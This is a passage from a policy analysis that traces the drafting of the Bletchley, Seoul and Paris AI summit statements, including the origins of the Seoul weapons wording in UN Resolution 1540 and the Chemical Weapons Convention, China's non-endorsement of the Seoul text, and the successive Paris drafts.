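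The Commission may also have influenced the passage that allows countries to use "classifications and categorisations of risk" that suit their own laws, since the EU's AI legislation uses categories of risk. But China's initiative, from the same month, also called for "tiered and category-based management" of AI. Either could have been behind the phrase, or the British could have written it to please both. It is hard to trace wording to a particular government when several want similar things.

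### Developing countries and access to technology

Developing countries had reasons to be wary of a text about weapons, because the countries that have AI may feel entitled to withhold it if it looks like a weapons technology. According to Cuéllar, some delegates wanted attention to technology transfer and to spreading the benefits of AI. Participants also raised the problem that developing countries often lack the technology to build AI but will still feel its effects, according to the UK government's summary of 2 November. The declaration welcomes policies that help developing countries build AI capacity.

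But "biotechnology" probably would not have reassured them. Biotechnology is an industry that produces vaccines, seeds and medicines, and many of these countries want more of it. Governments that endorsed the declaration were "especially concerned" about risks in the whole field. "Biological weapons" would have limited that concern to weapons that almost every country has already renounced, so a negotiator worried about access to technology should, if anything, have preferred the harsher phrase.

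Their later behaviour also counts against this explanation. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the Bletchley text in November 2023 and, less than seven months later, the Seoul statement, which mentions chemical and biological weapons. They could have changed their minds, or found Seoul's careful wording easier to accept. But the explanation would need a record of one of these governments objecting in October 2023, and none is known.

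### Accidents as well as attacks

"Biotechnology" also covers mistakes. A researcher who follows a model's faulty advice might accidentally create a dangerous organism, which would not normally be called a weapon. Both the draft and the final text refer to catastrophic harm that is "either deliberate or unintentional", so the British intended to cover both from at least 16 October. Wu also spoke at the summit about reducing the "unintended harms" of frontier models, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*.

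The sentence lists fields in which things might go wrong, which supports this reading. "Biological weapons" is not a field and would have fitted badly beside cybersecurity, so even a drafter with no political motive might have avoided it.

This explains the word "biotechnology" better than it explains why the rest of the declaration doesn't mention weapons. The declaration could have included a sentence about them, as the G7's code does. That code covers risks "whether accidental or intentional" and still gives weapons as an example.

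There is also little sign that officials were thinking specifically about biological accidents. On biology, the roundtable summary on misuse mentions only "bad actors". The UK's summary of 2 November includes a suggestion that governments consider "accidents and mistakes", but this refers to how often a machine fails, not to laboratories. A British drafting note about laboratory accidents would strengthen this explanation considerably. The explanation would be weaker if an earlier draft had a separate sentence on weapons, because someone must then have had another reason for removing that sentence.

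### A text for a broad group

The British wanted a wide range of countries at Bletchley. According to Michael Frank's debrief for CSIS, nine of those that attended belonged to none of the main existing forums on AI: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Whatever they thought about biological weapons, every extra detail in the text gave someone a chance to object, and the British had little time.

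The participants disagreed about what the problem was. Martin, in his account for the Blavatnik School of Government, described a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" between people who feared human extinction, optimists who saw mostly benefits, and a middle group who saw a series of separate, manageable dangers, including easier access to biological weapons. He called the declaration "relatively thin on detail". All three groups could accept a short list of domains because it leaves open what might happen in them.

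The main difficulty with this explanation is that the British did not avoid contentious language in the draft. They sent 28 governments a text saying that AI systems might seek to "increase their own influence", which was surely more contentious than a mention of terrorists using a toxin. They were prepared to propose strong language about control and then drop it, yet they seem not to have tried the same with weapons.

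They may have thought it unnecessary to mention weapons, because anyone who knew the agenda would understand what was meant. Or they may have avoided it because naming weapons could have brought each country's arms-control officials into a negotiation that digital ministries were otherwise handling, and slowed it down. That is a guess, but the Seoul ministers' officials later agreed on such wording in about two weeks.

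The Seoul list suggests that Frank was broadly right to expect easy agreement on biological dangers. But the British could not have known that in October 2023, and they may have left out the word "weapons" for fear of objections that no one would have raised.

An earlier British draft would be the best evidence for deciding between these explanations. If it named biological weapons, someone still unidentified persuaded the hosts to remove the term before 16 October. If it already used "biotechnology", the hosts chose the word before any other government had seen the text.

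## Where did Seoul's words on chemical and biological weapons come from?

Most of Seoul's wording on chemical and biological weapons probably came from UN Security Council Resolution 1540 and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a few phrases from people who test AI models. Officials seem to have combined a description of the danger that governments had accepted years earlier with a new, cautious claim about AI. No published draft or official's account confirms this. The only evidence is similar wording, and some of the phrases are common enough to have come from elsewhere.

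### The phrases and their closest matches

| Words in paragraph 1.3 | Closest earlier official wording | How close |
|---|---|---|
| "chemical or biological weapons, as well as their means of delivery" | Resolution 1540: "nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as their means of delivery" | Almost identical, apart from "nuclear" |
| "non-state actors" | Resolution 1540: "non-State actors" | Identical, but a common term |
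| "development, production, acquisition or use" | Chemical Weapons Convention: "development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, retention, transfer and use" | Same four nouns in the same order, three others left out |
| "Chemical Weapons Convention and Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention" | Resolution 1540 lists the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then these two | Same names in the same order, without the nuclear treaty |
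| "in accordance with each state's obligations" | Resolution 1540: "treaties to which they are parties" | Similar purpose, different words |
| "meaningfully assist" | Chemical Weapons Convention: "assist, encourage or induce, in any way" | Same verb, but a much narrower scope |
| "without appropriate mitigations" | The US executive order of October 2023 covered models even if they had safeguards | Same idea, different words |

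The best match is "as well as their means of delivery", which is exactly how the UN Security Council worded it in the first line of the resolution. Elsewhere the Council mostly wrote "and their means of delivery", so whoever borrowed the phrase probably worked from the opening, or from a later document that repeats it. The phrase is also odd in a text about AI, because someone who started from a worry about chatbots would be unlikely to think of missiles and rockets.

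The names of the treaties are further evidence. In two places, removing the nuclear item from the resolution's wording leaves the Seoul wording, and the two matches together are more persuasive than either alone. The resolution also leaves out radiological weapons, as the ministers did, whereas the G7's Hiroshima code and the US executive order cover all four CBRN categories.

"Non-state actors" is weaker evidence, because the term appears in both the code and the order. An official could have taken it from either, or already known it.

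The list of acts is harder to trace. In the preamble to the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, governments aimed at a complete ban on seven activities. The Seoul list includes the first three and the last. The other three cover keeping a weapon or passing it on, where advice from an AI model would probably matter less. But the wording in a footnote to Resolution 1540, "design, development, production or use", is nearly as close, and the US order lists "development, acquisition, and use of biological weapons by non-state actors". Any of these could have been the source, or a drafter who knew the field could have written the list from memory.

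The biological convention is a poorer match for Seoul's wording. The BWC Implementation Support Unit, a small UN office that serves the convention's members, summarises their main duty in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Members promise never "to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological weapons. That list does not include "use", although the office considers that the convention "effectively prohibits" it.

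Every item in the ministers' list of laws has a counterpart in the resolution except human rights law. That item presumably came from AI diplomacy, where references to human rights are routine.

### The words from model testing

The word "assist" has a history in weapons law. The first article of the *CWC Treaty*, published by the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, prohibits members from ever helping anyone "in any way" to do what the convention bans. The biological convention contains a similar duty, and Resolution 1540 requires every government to outlaw assistance to non-state actors who seek these weapons.

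The ministers kept the conventions' verb, "assist", but narrowed it. The conventions forbid any help at all, while the Seoul statement says that a model's risk could be severe only if the help it gives is "meaningful". This is sensible because a developer, unlike a government, can't promise to give poisoners no help. A general-purpose model that contains enough chemistry to be useful to students will also contain some that a poisoner could use.

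The adverb therefore probably came from people who test models, because they have to separate useful help from trivial help. The RAND study that Michael Frank of CSIS mentioned after Bletchley had that aim, so the idea was circulating six months before Seoul, though nothing shows that anyone at Seoul had it in mind.

"Without appropriate mitigations" also resembles the language of testing. Evaluators often want to know what a model can do with its safeguards removed, because users find ways around safeguards and thieves might copy the model without them. The technology firms had used similar terms on the summit's first day, when they promised to explain how their mitigations would keep models from breaching their thresholds, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The governments' text came out a day later, so the officials working on it very likely knew the firms' text.

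A smaller detail also suggests that someone with technical knowledge worked on these paragraphs. In the passage on weapons, the AI Seoul Summit statement refers only to a model's "capability". In the next paragraph, on evading human oversight, ministers wrote "capability or propensity". A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. The distinction fits the two dangers. A model can help a user who intends to build a weapon without having any harmful tendency itself, but a model that evades oversight may be acting on a tendency nobody asked for.

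Company officials could have contributed some of this language, but their presence at the ministers' session is not evidence that they did. Jason Kwon of OpenAI and Tom Lue of Google DeepMind joined the session, according to Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*. Governments had been exchanging drafts for two weeks by then.

### What the borrowed words achieved

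Because the wording was borrowed, governments had little new to agree on. The Security Council had declared in its 2004 resolution that the spread of these weapons threatened international peace. That finding allowed it to set binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, according to a briefing by the London think tank Chatham House. All 27 countries that endorsed the Seoul statement belong to the UN, so the resolution already bound them, and 26 had also joined both conventions.

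The new part was the claim that an AI model might help. Ministers qualified this claim with "could", "potential" and "meaningfully", but they did not qualify the part of the sentence about the weapons, as one would expect if they had agreed about the weapons long before.

They also avoided accusing any state by naming only non-state actors, such as terrorists, whom nobody at a summit represents or defends. Frank noticed a similar restriction at Bletchley, where participants seemed to discuss cyberattacks only by non-state actors, although officials in Washington worried a great deal about China. He thought it would have been odd to invite China and then start an argument between rivals.

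Discussions of states' own chemical weapons can quickly turn into accusations. In November 2025 Israel's ambassador accused Iran of secretly developing chemical weapons from pharmaceuticals and supplying them to allied militias (Eshcar (2025), in *Thirtieth session of the Conference of the State Parties*). The following year Iran's mission to the UN called on other countries to compel Israel to join every treaty against weapons of mass destruction, according to *Iran urges international community to compel Israel to join WMD prohibition treaties* (2026), a report by the Iranian state media outlet Press TV. Iran did not endorse the Seoul statement, but the exchange suggests the kind of dispute a sentence about governments' weapons might have started.

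States and other groups are harder to separate in practice. Eshcar also complained of "malign interaction" between certain states and terrorist organisations. Under Resolution 1540's test of "lawful authority", people could disagree about how to classify a militia that a foreign government arms and directs. The Seoul ministers did not have to settle that question because they named no groups.

### Why are nuclear weapons missing?

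The omission of nuclear weapons is puzzling because the resolution ministers cited lists them first. The G7 members and the EU, which all endorsed the Seoul statement, had also included nuclear risks in the Hiroshima code less than seven months earlier.

The simplest reason for leaving out nuclear weapons would be that AI adds less to the nuclear danger. A group that wants a nuclear device needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a model can't provide and which governments guard. Biological weapons are "relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal" compared with other weapons of mass destruction, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, which also sees a growing risk that terrorists will obtain them. A text about what a model can contribute might reasonably concentrate on weapons for which knowledge and skill are a larger part of the difficulty. This explains giving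 nuclear weapons lower priority better than it explains omitting them entirely, since the G7 and the Americans listed them even though they presumably also knew that the materials were hard to get.

Secrecy may also explain why the Seoul ministers named chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones. They planned for their AI safety institutes to share evaluation datasets, "as appropriate". A good set of test questions about nuclear weapons design might reveal secrets, so countries with nuclear weapons would be reluctant to share one, and other countries would struggle to write one. But the same problem affects biological and chemical testing to some degree, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out. Ministers could also have named the nuclear risk without promising to share any tests. No known document from the summit gives secrecy as a reason.

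The politics of nuclear weapons may have mattered more. France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States all have them, and Israel neither confirms nor denies that it does. Ministers could cite treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons for everybody. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-armed states and under which the other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. India and Israel have never joined it, and India has long called it discriminatory. Mexico and New Zealand have joined a newer treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and they might have wanted a stronger statement than the nuclear powers could accept.

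Still, ministers could easily have avoided the problem by adding "nuclear" to the list of weapons and citing only Resolution 1540, which already binds India and Israel. A sentence about terrorists doesn't threaten any government's own arsenal. Even the Security Council's five permanent members, all nuclear powers, accepted the mention of nuclear weapons in a resolution about non-state actors.

It is also possible that officials left nuclear matters to other meetings. Nearly 100 countries took part in a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. The Manila Times (2024) reported that officials there agreed, in a non-binding declaration, that humans and not AI should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. But that agreement was about how states control weapons they already have, so the summit wouldn't have been the obvious place to discuss a terrorist who asks a commercial model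 for help.

The most likely explanation is that Seoul's wording followed British usage. Sunak's speech before Bletchley and the British summary of the misuse roundtable had both named chemical and biological weapons. If the British also drafted the safety paragraphs for Seoul, as their interest in the subject suggests, they may have named the same two and shortened the borrowed phrases to match. The word "nuclear" may never have been in the draft, in which case nobody had to object to it. The difficulties over the Non-Proliferation Treaty would then have given other governments a reason not to suggest adding it.

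The draft that EU officials saw on 8 May 2024 would help test this. If it mentions nuclear weapons, somebody asked to remove the mention in the following two weeks, and the political explanation becomes much stronger.

### Israel and "each state's obligations"

The qualifier "in accordance with each state's obligations" matters most for Israel, the only endorser whose obligations under the two conventions differ from the others'.

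The UN disarmament office's *Lists of States Parties, Signatory States and Non-Signatory States* shows 185 members of the biological convention, including every country that endorsed the Seoul statement except Israel. Israel is among eight countries that had neither signed nor joined. The list fits the date of the summit, because the 186th member, Tuvalu, joined on 28 June 2024, according to the United Nations' *Report on universalization activities* (2024).

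All the Seoul countries except Israel are full members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as a table from the OPCW (2018) shows. Israel has signed the convention but not ratified it, so it has only a weak duty not to undermine the treaty's purpose. By August 2025 the convention had 193 members, and Israel was still the only country to have signed without ratifying, according to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025). Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed.

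Neither position seems likely to change soon. In late 2024 the United Nations listed Israel under "No action expected in near future" for the biological convention, and Iran's complaint of December 2026 implies that Israel had still not joined. Israel prefers to deal with disarmament regionally and has never made a public policy statement on biological weapons, according to *Israel Biological Overview* by NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce such threats. Israeli officials insisted in 2013 that their government would ratify the chemical convention once others in the region had done so, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Israel also facing questions about chemical weapons*.

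Israel does have other obligations. Eshcar told the OPCW conference that Israel is a party to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and that it follows international controls on exporting materials for making them. He called Resolution 1540 "more crucial than ever". The resolution binds Israel like every other UN member, and it is the only one of the three weapons texts on the ministers' list that deals mainly with non-state actors. Israel's duties on the danger described in paragraph 1.3 are therefore much the same as its neighbours'.

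The phrase therefore accommodates Israel, but officials probably didn't write it for that reason. Diplomats add such qualifiers by habit. In Resolution 1540 the Security Council encouraged governments to implement the treaties "to which they are party", and used similar words several more times. The ministers' list also includes human rights law, where governments' obligations vary far more. Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, for example, had not joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main human rights treaties, so officials would have had reason to add the qualifier even if Israel had not attended.

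Israel could also easily accept the rest of the sentence. A country can act "consistently with" a convention that it hasn't joined, and the ministers didn't ask anyone to join. Showing that the qualifier was a concession to Israel would require both an earlier draft without it and an Israeli request to add it.

### What officials said about the text

No British or Korean official appears to have published an account of the drafting. The public statements from the time are about results. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, spoke about his country's leadership on AI governance and about sharing its work on low-power AI chips. *DICT Philippines Participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024), an account of the Philippine delegation's part, mentions the wording on weapons and international law but does not explain where it came from.

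The fullest official description is the press release that the UK government issued on the day, which describes a stronger commitment than the ministers' statement does. The ministers wrote only that they "plan to collaborate" to identify thresholds, but the release opens by stating that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks". In it, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, promised that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds". Identifying thresholds is a task for experts, but governments would have to set them together, which the ministers had not agreed to do.

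The ministers' word "ambition" is still in the release, which says countries have "set the ambition of developing proposals". A careful reader could have worked out from this that the thresholds did not exist yet.

The release's summary of the danger is also looser. The press office changed "non-state actors" to "malicious actors" and dropped "meaningfully", so on a literal reading a severe risk could arise from any help. It may just have wanted plainer English, but the changes removed two of the limits that had made the sentence easy to endorse. A government that had agreed to a statement about non-state actors might not have agreed to one about all malicious actors.

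The notes for editors do quote the original wording and cite both weapons conventions, but they leave out the qualifier about each state's obligations. They also leave out the ministers' references to human rights law and to Resolution 1540, which is probably the source of much of the sentence.

Computer Weekly went further than the release. It reported in its headline that 27 nations and the EU had agreed "to set red lines on AI risk", and its article described them as committed to shared thresholds. Near the end, it quotes Beth Barnes, the head of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Commenting on the companies' commitments, she called an international agreement on red lines "vital" but did not announce one.

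"Red line" is also the wrong name for the ministers' thresholds, which concern a model's risk without safeguards. A developer could cross one and still release the model if its safeguards were good enough. The pledges companies made the day before were closer to red lines. The article did keep the ministers' term "non-state actors", and its reporter noticed that the statement "lacked specificity".

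## Why did China endorse the Bletchley and Paris texts but not Seoul's?

No Chinese official appears to have explained why China did not endorse the Seoul text. The weapons wording probably wasn't the main reason, because China had accepted most of it at the UN twenty years earlier and a Chinese standards body later published a blunter warning. It seems more likely that China stayed out because the hosts had not invited it to the leaders' session that the ministers were building on, and because the ministers took on testing work that affected China more than most of the countries present.

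### Who endorsed which text

| Countries | Bletchley | Seoul (ministers) | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, China, Ireland | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mexico | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Zealand | Joined October 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, the United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Rwanda, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes |

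The Seoul text is the only one of the three that names weapons, and the only one China did not endorse. The weapons language could be the reason, but with only three texts to compare, anything else unique to Seoul explains the pattern equally well, including its thresholds, safety institutes and hosts.

Brazil and Ireland also endorsed the Bletchley and Paris texts but not Seoul's, and neither has an obvious reason to object to a clause about terrorists and chemical or biological weapons. Both have long belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. Ireland is also a member of the EU, which endorsed the Seoul statement after showing the drafts to its member governments, so a serious Irish objection is very unlikely. Even if the weapons clause explained China's absence, Brazil's and Ireland's would need a different explanation.

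Brazil and Ireland may have been absent from the ministers' sessions, which would explain why they did not endorse the Seoul statement. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the main participants in those sessions, but not Brazil or Ireland. This is weak evidence, since the list also omits Chile, Kenya and Mexico, which all endorsed the statement.

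A country's absence from a declaration's original list of supporters can mean little. New Zealand was not represented at Bletchley, so it had no occasion to endorse the declaration in 2023. It joined almost a year later, when its technology minister, Judith Collins, called the declaration "an important international agreement", according to the New Zealand government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*. None of the three countries missing from Seoul's list appears to have joined late.

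### China at the Seoul summit

China's absence from the list looks more deliberate than Brazil's or Ireland's, because Chinese officials certainly attended. The UK government wrote that China sent people from government, companies, universities and civil society, and that it "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety". The UK looked forward to "continued engagement with China" but did not explain why China was missing from the list. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministerial meetings but was "not part of the agreements", and Landi's *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (2024) reported the same. Trivium, a firm that follows Chinese policy, headlined its newsletter *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024).

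It isn't certain that China refused to endorse the Seoul text. The hosts may have negotiated it with a narrower group and never expected China's endorsement. Or China may have run out of time. EU officials saw drafts only two weeks before the summit, and a delegation that needs approval from several ministries at home could easily have missed the deadline. A rushed timetable could also explain why Brazil didn't endorse the text, though 27 other governments did so in time.

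### The weapons clause

Seoul's weapons clause could plausibly explain why China did not endorse that text. China may have feared, as it may have before Bletchley, that naming weapons would help the United States justify its restrictions on AI chips. Bletchley's mention of "biotechnology" carried less of that risk, and the Paris statement carried none.

But China had accepted the underlying law long before. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. As a permanent member of the Security Council, it voted in 2004 for Resolution 1540, from which the Seoul ministers probably took much of their sentence. China might have been more likely to object to human rights law, which the ministers also list, but it later endorsed a Paris statement that also refers to human rights law.

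The only new claim was that AI might help, and Chinese institutions have since made it themselves. On 9 September 2024, less than four months after the summit, the national standards committee TC260 released an AI Safety Governance Framework, which SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) reproduces in English. The committee wrote the framework to implement China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

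Version 2.0, released in September 2025, covers catastrophic risks in more depth. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), it warns that knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and the ability to make them, could slip out of control. It says a model's training data might include the basic science of such weapons, and a model able to look up further documents could supply the rest. One remedy it proposes is keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data.

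China Daily, a state newspaper, quotes a passage very close to Seoul's. According to the passage, extremists or terrorists could use AI to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons", while the Seoul ministers referred to "development, production, acquisition or use". The Chinese drafters included nuclear weapons, which the ministers left out, and did not require AI's help to be "meaningful". Their main qualification was that the danger arises if nobody governs these capabilities effectively.

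The framework is better evidence of what Chinese experts believe than of what Chinese diplomats would sign. It is neither binding nor a statement of foreign policy. TC260 and the national computer emergency centre, which both answer to China's internet regulator, published it with contributions from companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer concluded that its audience was mainly domestic, partly because the regulator launched it at a national cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later.

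Version 2.0 also came 16 months after Seoul, and models had improved a great deal in between. The best evidence of Chinese opinion before the summit is from 2023, when researchers in Beijing raised CBRN risks with British visitors unprompted and China's UN ambassador warned about terrorists misusing AI. China could still have objected to the clause, but this evidence means it would have objected to signing such a sentence alongside the other signatories, or to what Washington might do with it, rather than to the idea that AI could help terrorists make weapons.

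### What China has agreed with the United States

If China objected to discussing weapons of mass destruction at all, it would presumably avoid the subject in talks with the United States too. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, eight days before the ministers' session in Seoul, but the published texts are too vague to show whether China avoided it there. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, described the result of the talks as "very limited consensus", with no agreement.

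In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical sentences on AI, which promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and don't mention weapons. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese version still uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, so it might not cover a terrorist's use of a model.

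The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). That agreement concerns the two countries' military use of AI, not its possible use by private groups.

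Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, compared more than 40 American and Chinese documents, from governments and companies, to find common ground. They left out topics they judged too sensitive. The topics they recommended for official talks included testing models for dangerous capabilities and preventing proliferation to non-state actors, and the Seoul clause combines these two. Overlap between documents doesn't guarantee agreement in a negotiation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that China found the clause unacceptable in principle. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) reports that biological risks from AI have also come up as a shared concern in discussion of the unofficial US–China talks.

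### Evaluations, thresholds and safety institutes

Countries that build frontier models took on more under the Seoul text than other countries did. In paragraph 1.2 of the AI Seoul Summit statement, ministers recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of potentially dangerous models developed in their own countries. This committed Mexico and New Zealand to very little. China had several leading developers, and its officials may not have wanted to encourage outsiders to test those companies' models, even though the ministers did not say the outsiders would be foreign.

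The Bletchley Declaration, which China endorsed, is milder than the Seoul text. It mentions evaluations and safety testing, but mainly as a responsibility of developers. It has no thresholds, and nothing like the Seoul ministers' plan to share evaluation datasets through their AI safety institutes.

These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, and in May 2024 most of the existing or planned ones were in rich democracies. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Canada, along with the EU's AI Office, which has a similar role. Ten countries and the EU had agreed the day before to link the institutes in a network. China had no counterpart then, but it later created the China AI Safety and Development Network, which Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares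 to the British and American institutes.

China could have overcome this obstacle, however. The ministers' text refers to safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", so a country without an institute could still take part, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed it. On the summit's first day, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to set thresholds. It would probably not have signed if Beijing had found that idea unacceptable.

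China may also have become more relaxed about testing since then. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the new dialogue to cover "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. But this is an American expectation from two and a half years after Seoul, and exchanging testing methods with one rival is different from joining a network of that rival's partners.

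### A summit led by US allies

Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* describes the summit series as led by Britain and the United States from the start. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration anyway, so American leadership alone can't explain why it didn't endorse the Seoul text.

At Bletchley, everyone including China agreed the declaration on the first day, and a narrower group met on the second. China's vice-minister attended that second meeting too but was missing from the group photograph, according to The Japan Times (2023). In Seoul, the narrower group met first. CSIS reports that the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, and the ministers began their text by "building upon" the priorities discussed on the first day. China would have been signing the follow-up to a meeting it had not been invited to.

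India, Indonesia and Kenya were also left out of the leaders' declaration but still endorsed the ministers' text. China had more reason to object to being left out, because it is the main rival of the United States, the country at the centre of the group. It may also have felt less need to go along, since Matt Clifford, who had helped bring China to Bletchley, doubted months later that Britain could still have got China to sign even the Bletchley declaration.

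The Paris summit differed from both earlier ones in that India co-chaired it, the guest list was far longer, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. China sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, whereas it had sent a vice-minister to Bletchley. RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that he offered to work with other countries to safeguard security and share the achievements of AI.

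The closest parallel is the conference on military AI that South Korea hosted in September 2024. China did not endorse its declaration on human control of nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The headline overstates the declaration, which was non-binding and could not have banned anything. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) reports that China's foreign ministry spoke of building an "open, just and effective mechanism". Two months later, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China thus accepted much the same principle in a setting where it was one of two equal parties. It may have treated the ministers' weapons clause the same way.

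### A preference for UN forums

China often argues that the UN should lead on AI, and its endorsements are consistent with that view. The phrase "existing international fora" occurs four times in the UK government's copy of the Bletchley Declaration. In the Élysée's text, the Paris participants cited UN resolutions and promised to start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel. In the Seoul statement, "UN" occurs only in the name of Resolution 1540. The ministers stressed "multilateral discussion" but did not specify where it should happen.

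Chinese diplomacy that year showed the same preference. In March, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more global governance of AI, with "equal emphasis on development and security", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024). In July, six weeks after the Seoul summit, China held a high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai, and the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity.

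A preference for the UN may partly explain why China didn't endorse the Seoul statement, and perhaps why Brazil didn't, since it also tends to favour the UN. It doesn't explain Ireland's decision, because Ireland's EU partners endorsed the statement. Favouring the UN also doesn't normally stop a government from endorsing other texts. Indonesia, for example, endorsed the Seoul statement, and four months later Wang greeted one of its ministers in his speech to a UN meeting on AI capacity-building, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024).

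## Why does the Paris statement name no weapons?

The French hosts probably never put weapons into the Paris statement, and there is no sign that another government asked them to. The wording was nearly complete by 30 January 2025, twelve days before the Élysée released it, and it named no weapons then either. That makes it unlikely that the omission came from a late American demand or from a footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI. More likely, the French treated "safety" as one subject, associated it with far-fetched fears about AI escaping control, and wanted a summit about something else.

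### The drafts, date by date

According to the Council of the European Union, the European Commission told EU governments on 19 November 2024 that it intended to endorse the summit's statements, and they authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. The earliest draft that anyone has described comes from the same period. Hersey (2024), in *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit*, an MLex article of 13 December, reported plans for a new global forum on AI governance, to which the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the network of national AI safety institutes would contribute. After the summit, Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, quoted a sentence from "an early draft" without dating it, so that draft may or may not be the December document.

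EU officials discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January. The first two have not become public, but *Leaked*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reproduces in full a draft dated 30 January, presumably the one they discussed the next day.

| Date | Version | Surviving evidence | What it contains on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2024 | Draft closing statement | Summary by Hersey | A role for the safety institutes in a new forum |
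| Unknown, probably before 30 January | "Early draft" | One sentence in an article by Hersey | "Clear monitoring" of earlier commitments |
| 14 and 21 January 2025 | Drafts for EU officials | None | Unknown |
| 30 January | Leaked draft | Full text | Participants only "note" the commitments |
| 4 February | "Final version" for EU approval | The 7 February copy, which has the same body | Same as the leaked draft |
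| 7 February | Copy with an updated title | Full text | Same, plus a footnote on civil uses |
| 11 February | Published statement | Full text | Same, with two more footnotes on other matters |

The leaked draft and the statement that the Élysée published are almost identical. The French replaced "XX countries" with "over 100 countries", and the published version has numbered paragraphs and three footnotes. Otherwise the six paragraphs match word for word, including a typo ("though" for "through") in the sentence about jobs. Neither version names a weapon, uses the word "misuse" or mentions severe risks.

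On 7 February the Council circulated the statement again "with a minor update in the title", so the body was presumably the same as on 4 February. That wording differs from the leaked draft in one sentence, the claim about a "mapping" of AI governance, which was gone again by 11 February.

The leaked draft already has the milder sentence that replaced the mapping, so the change may not have been the late retreat it looks like. Somebody may have added the mapping after 30 January and somebody else removed it, or the Commission may have been working from a version other than the leaked one. In either case, the change had nothing to do with safety.

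The available evidence suggests that no January draft had wording on severe risks, though one could still turn up. Hersey had seen an early draft and was complaining about the loss of safety language, yet he called the original mention of safety "modest". If the draft had included a sentence on biological weapons, he would very probably have reported it. On 4 February, Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported that the organisers had lowered their ambitions again. That story led with human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance.

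### How the safety language got weaker

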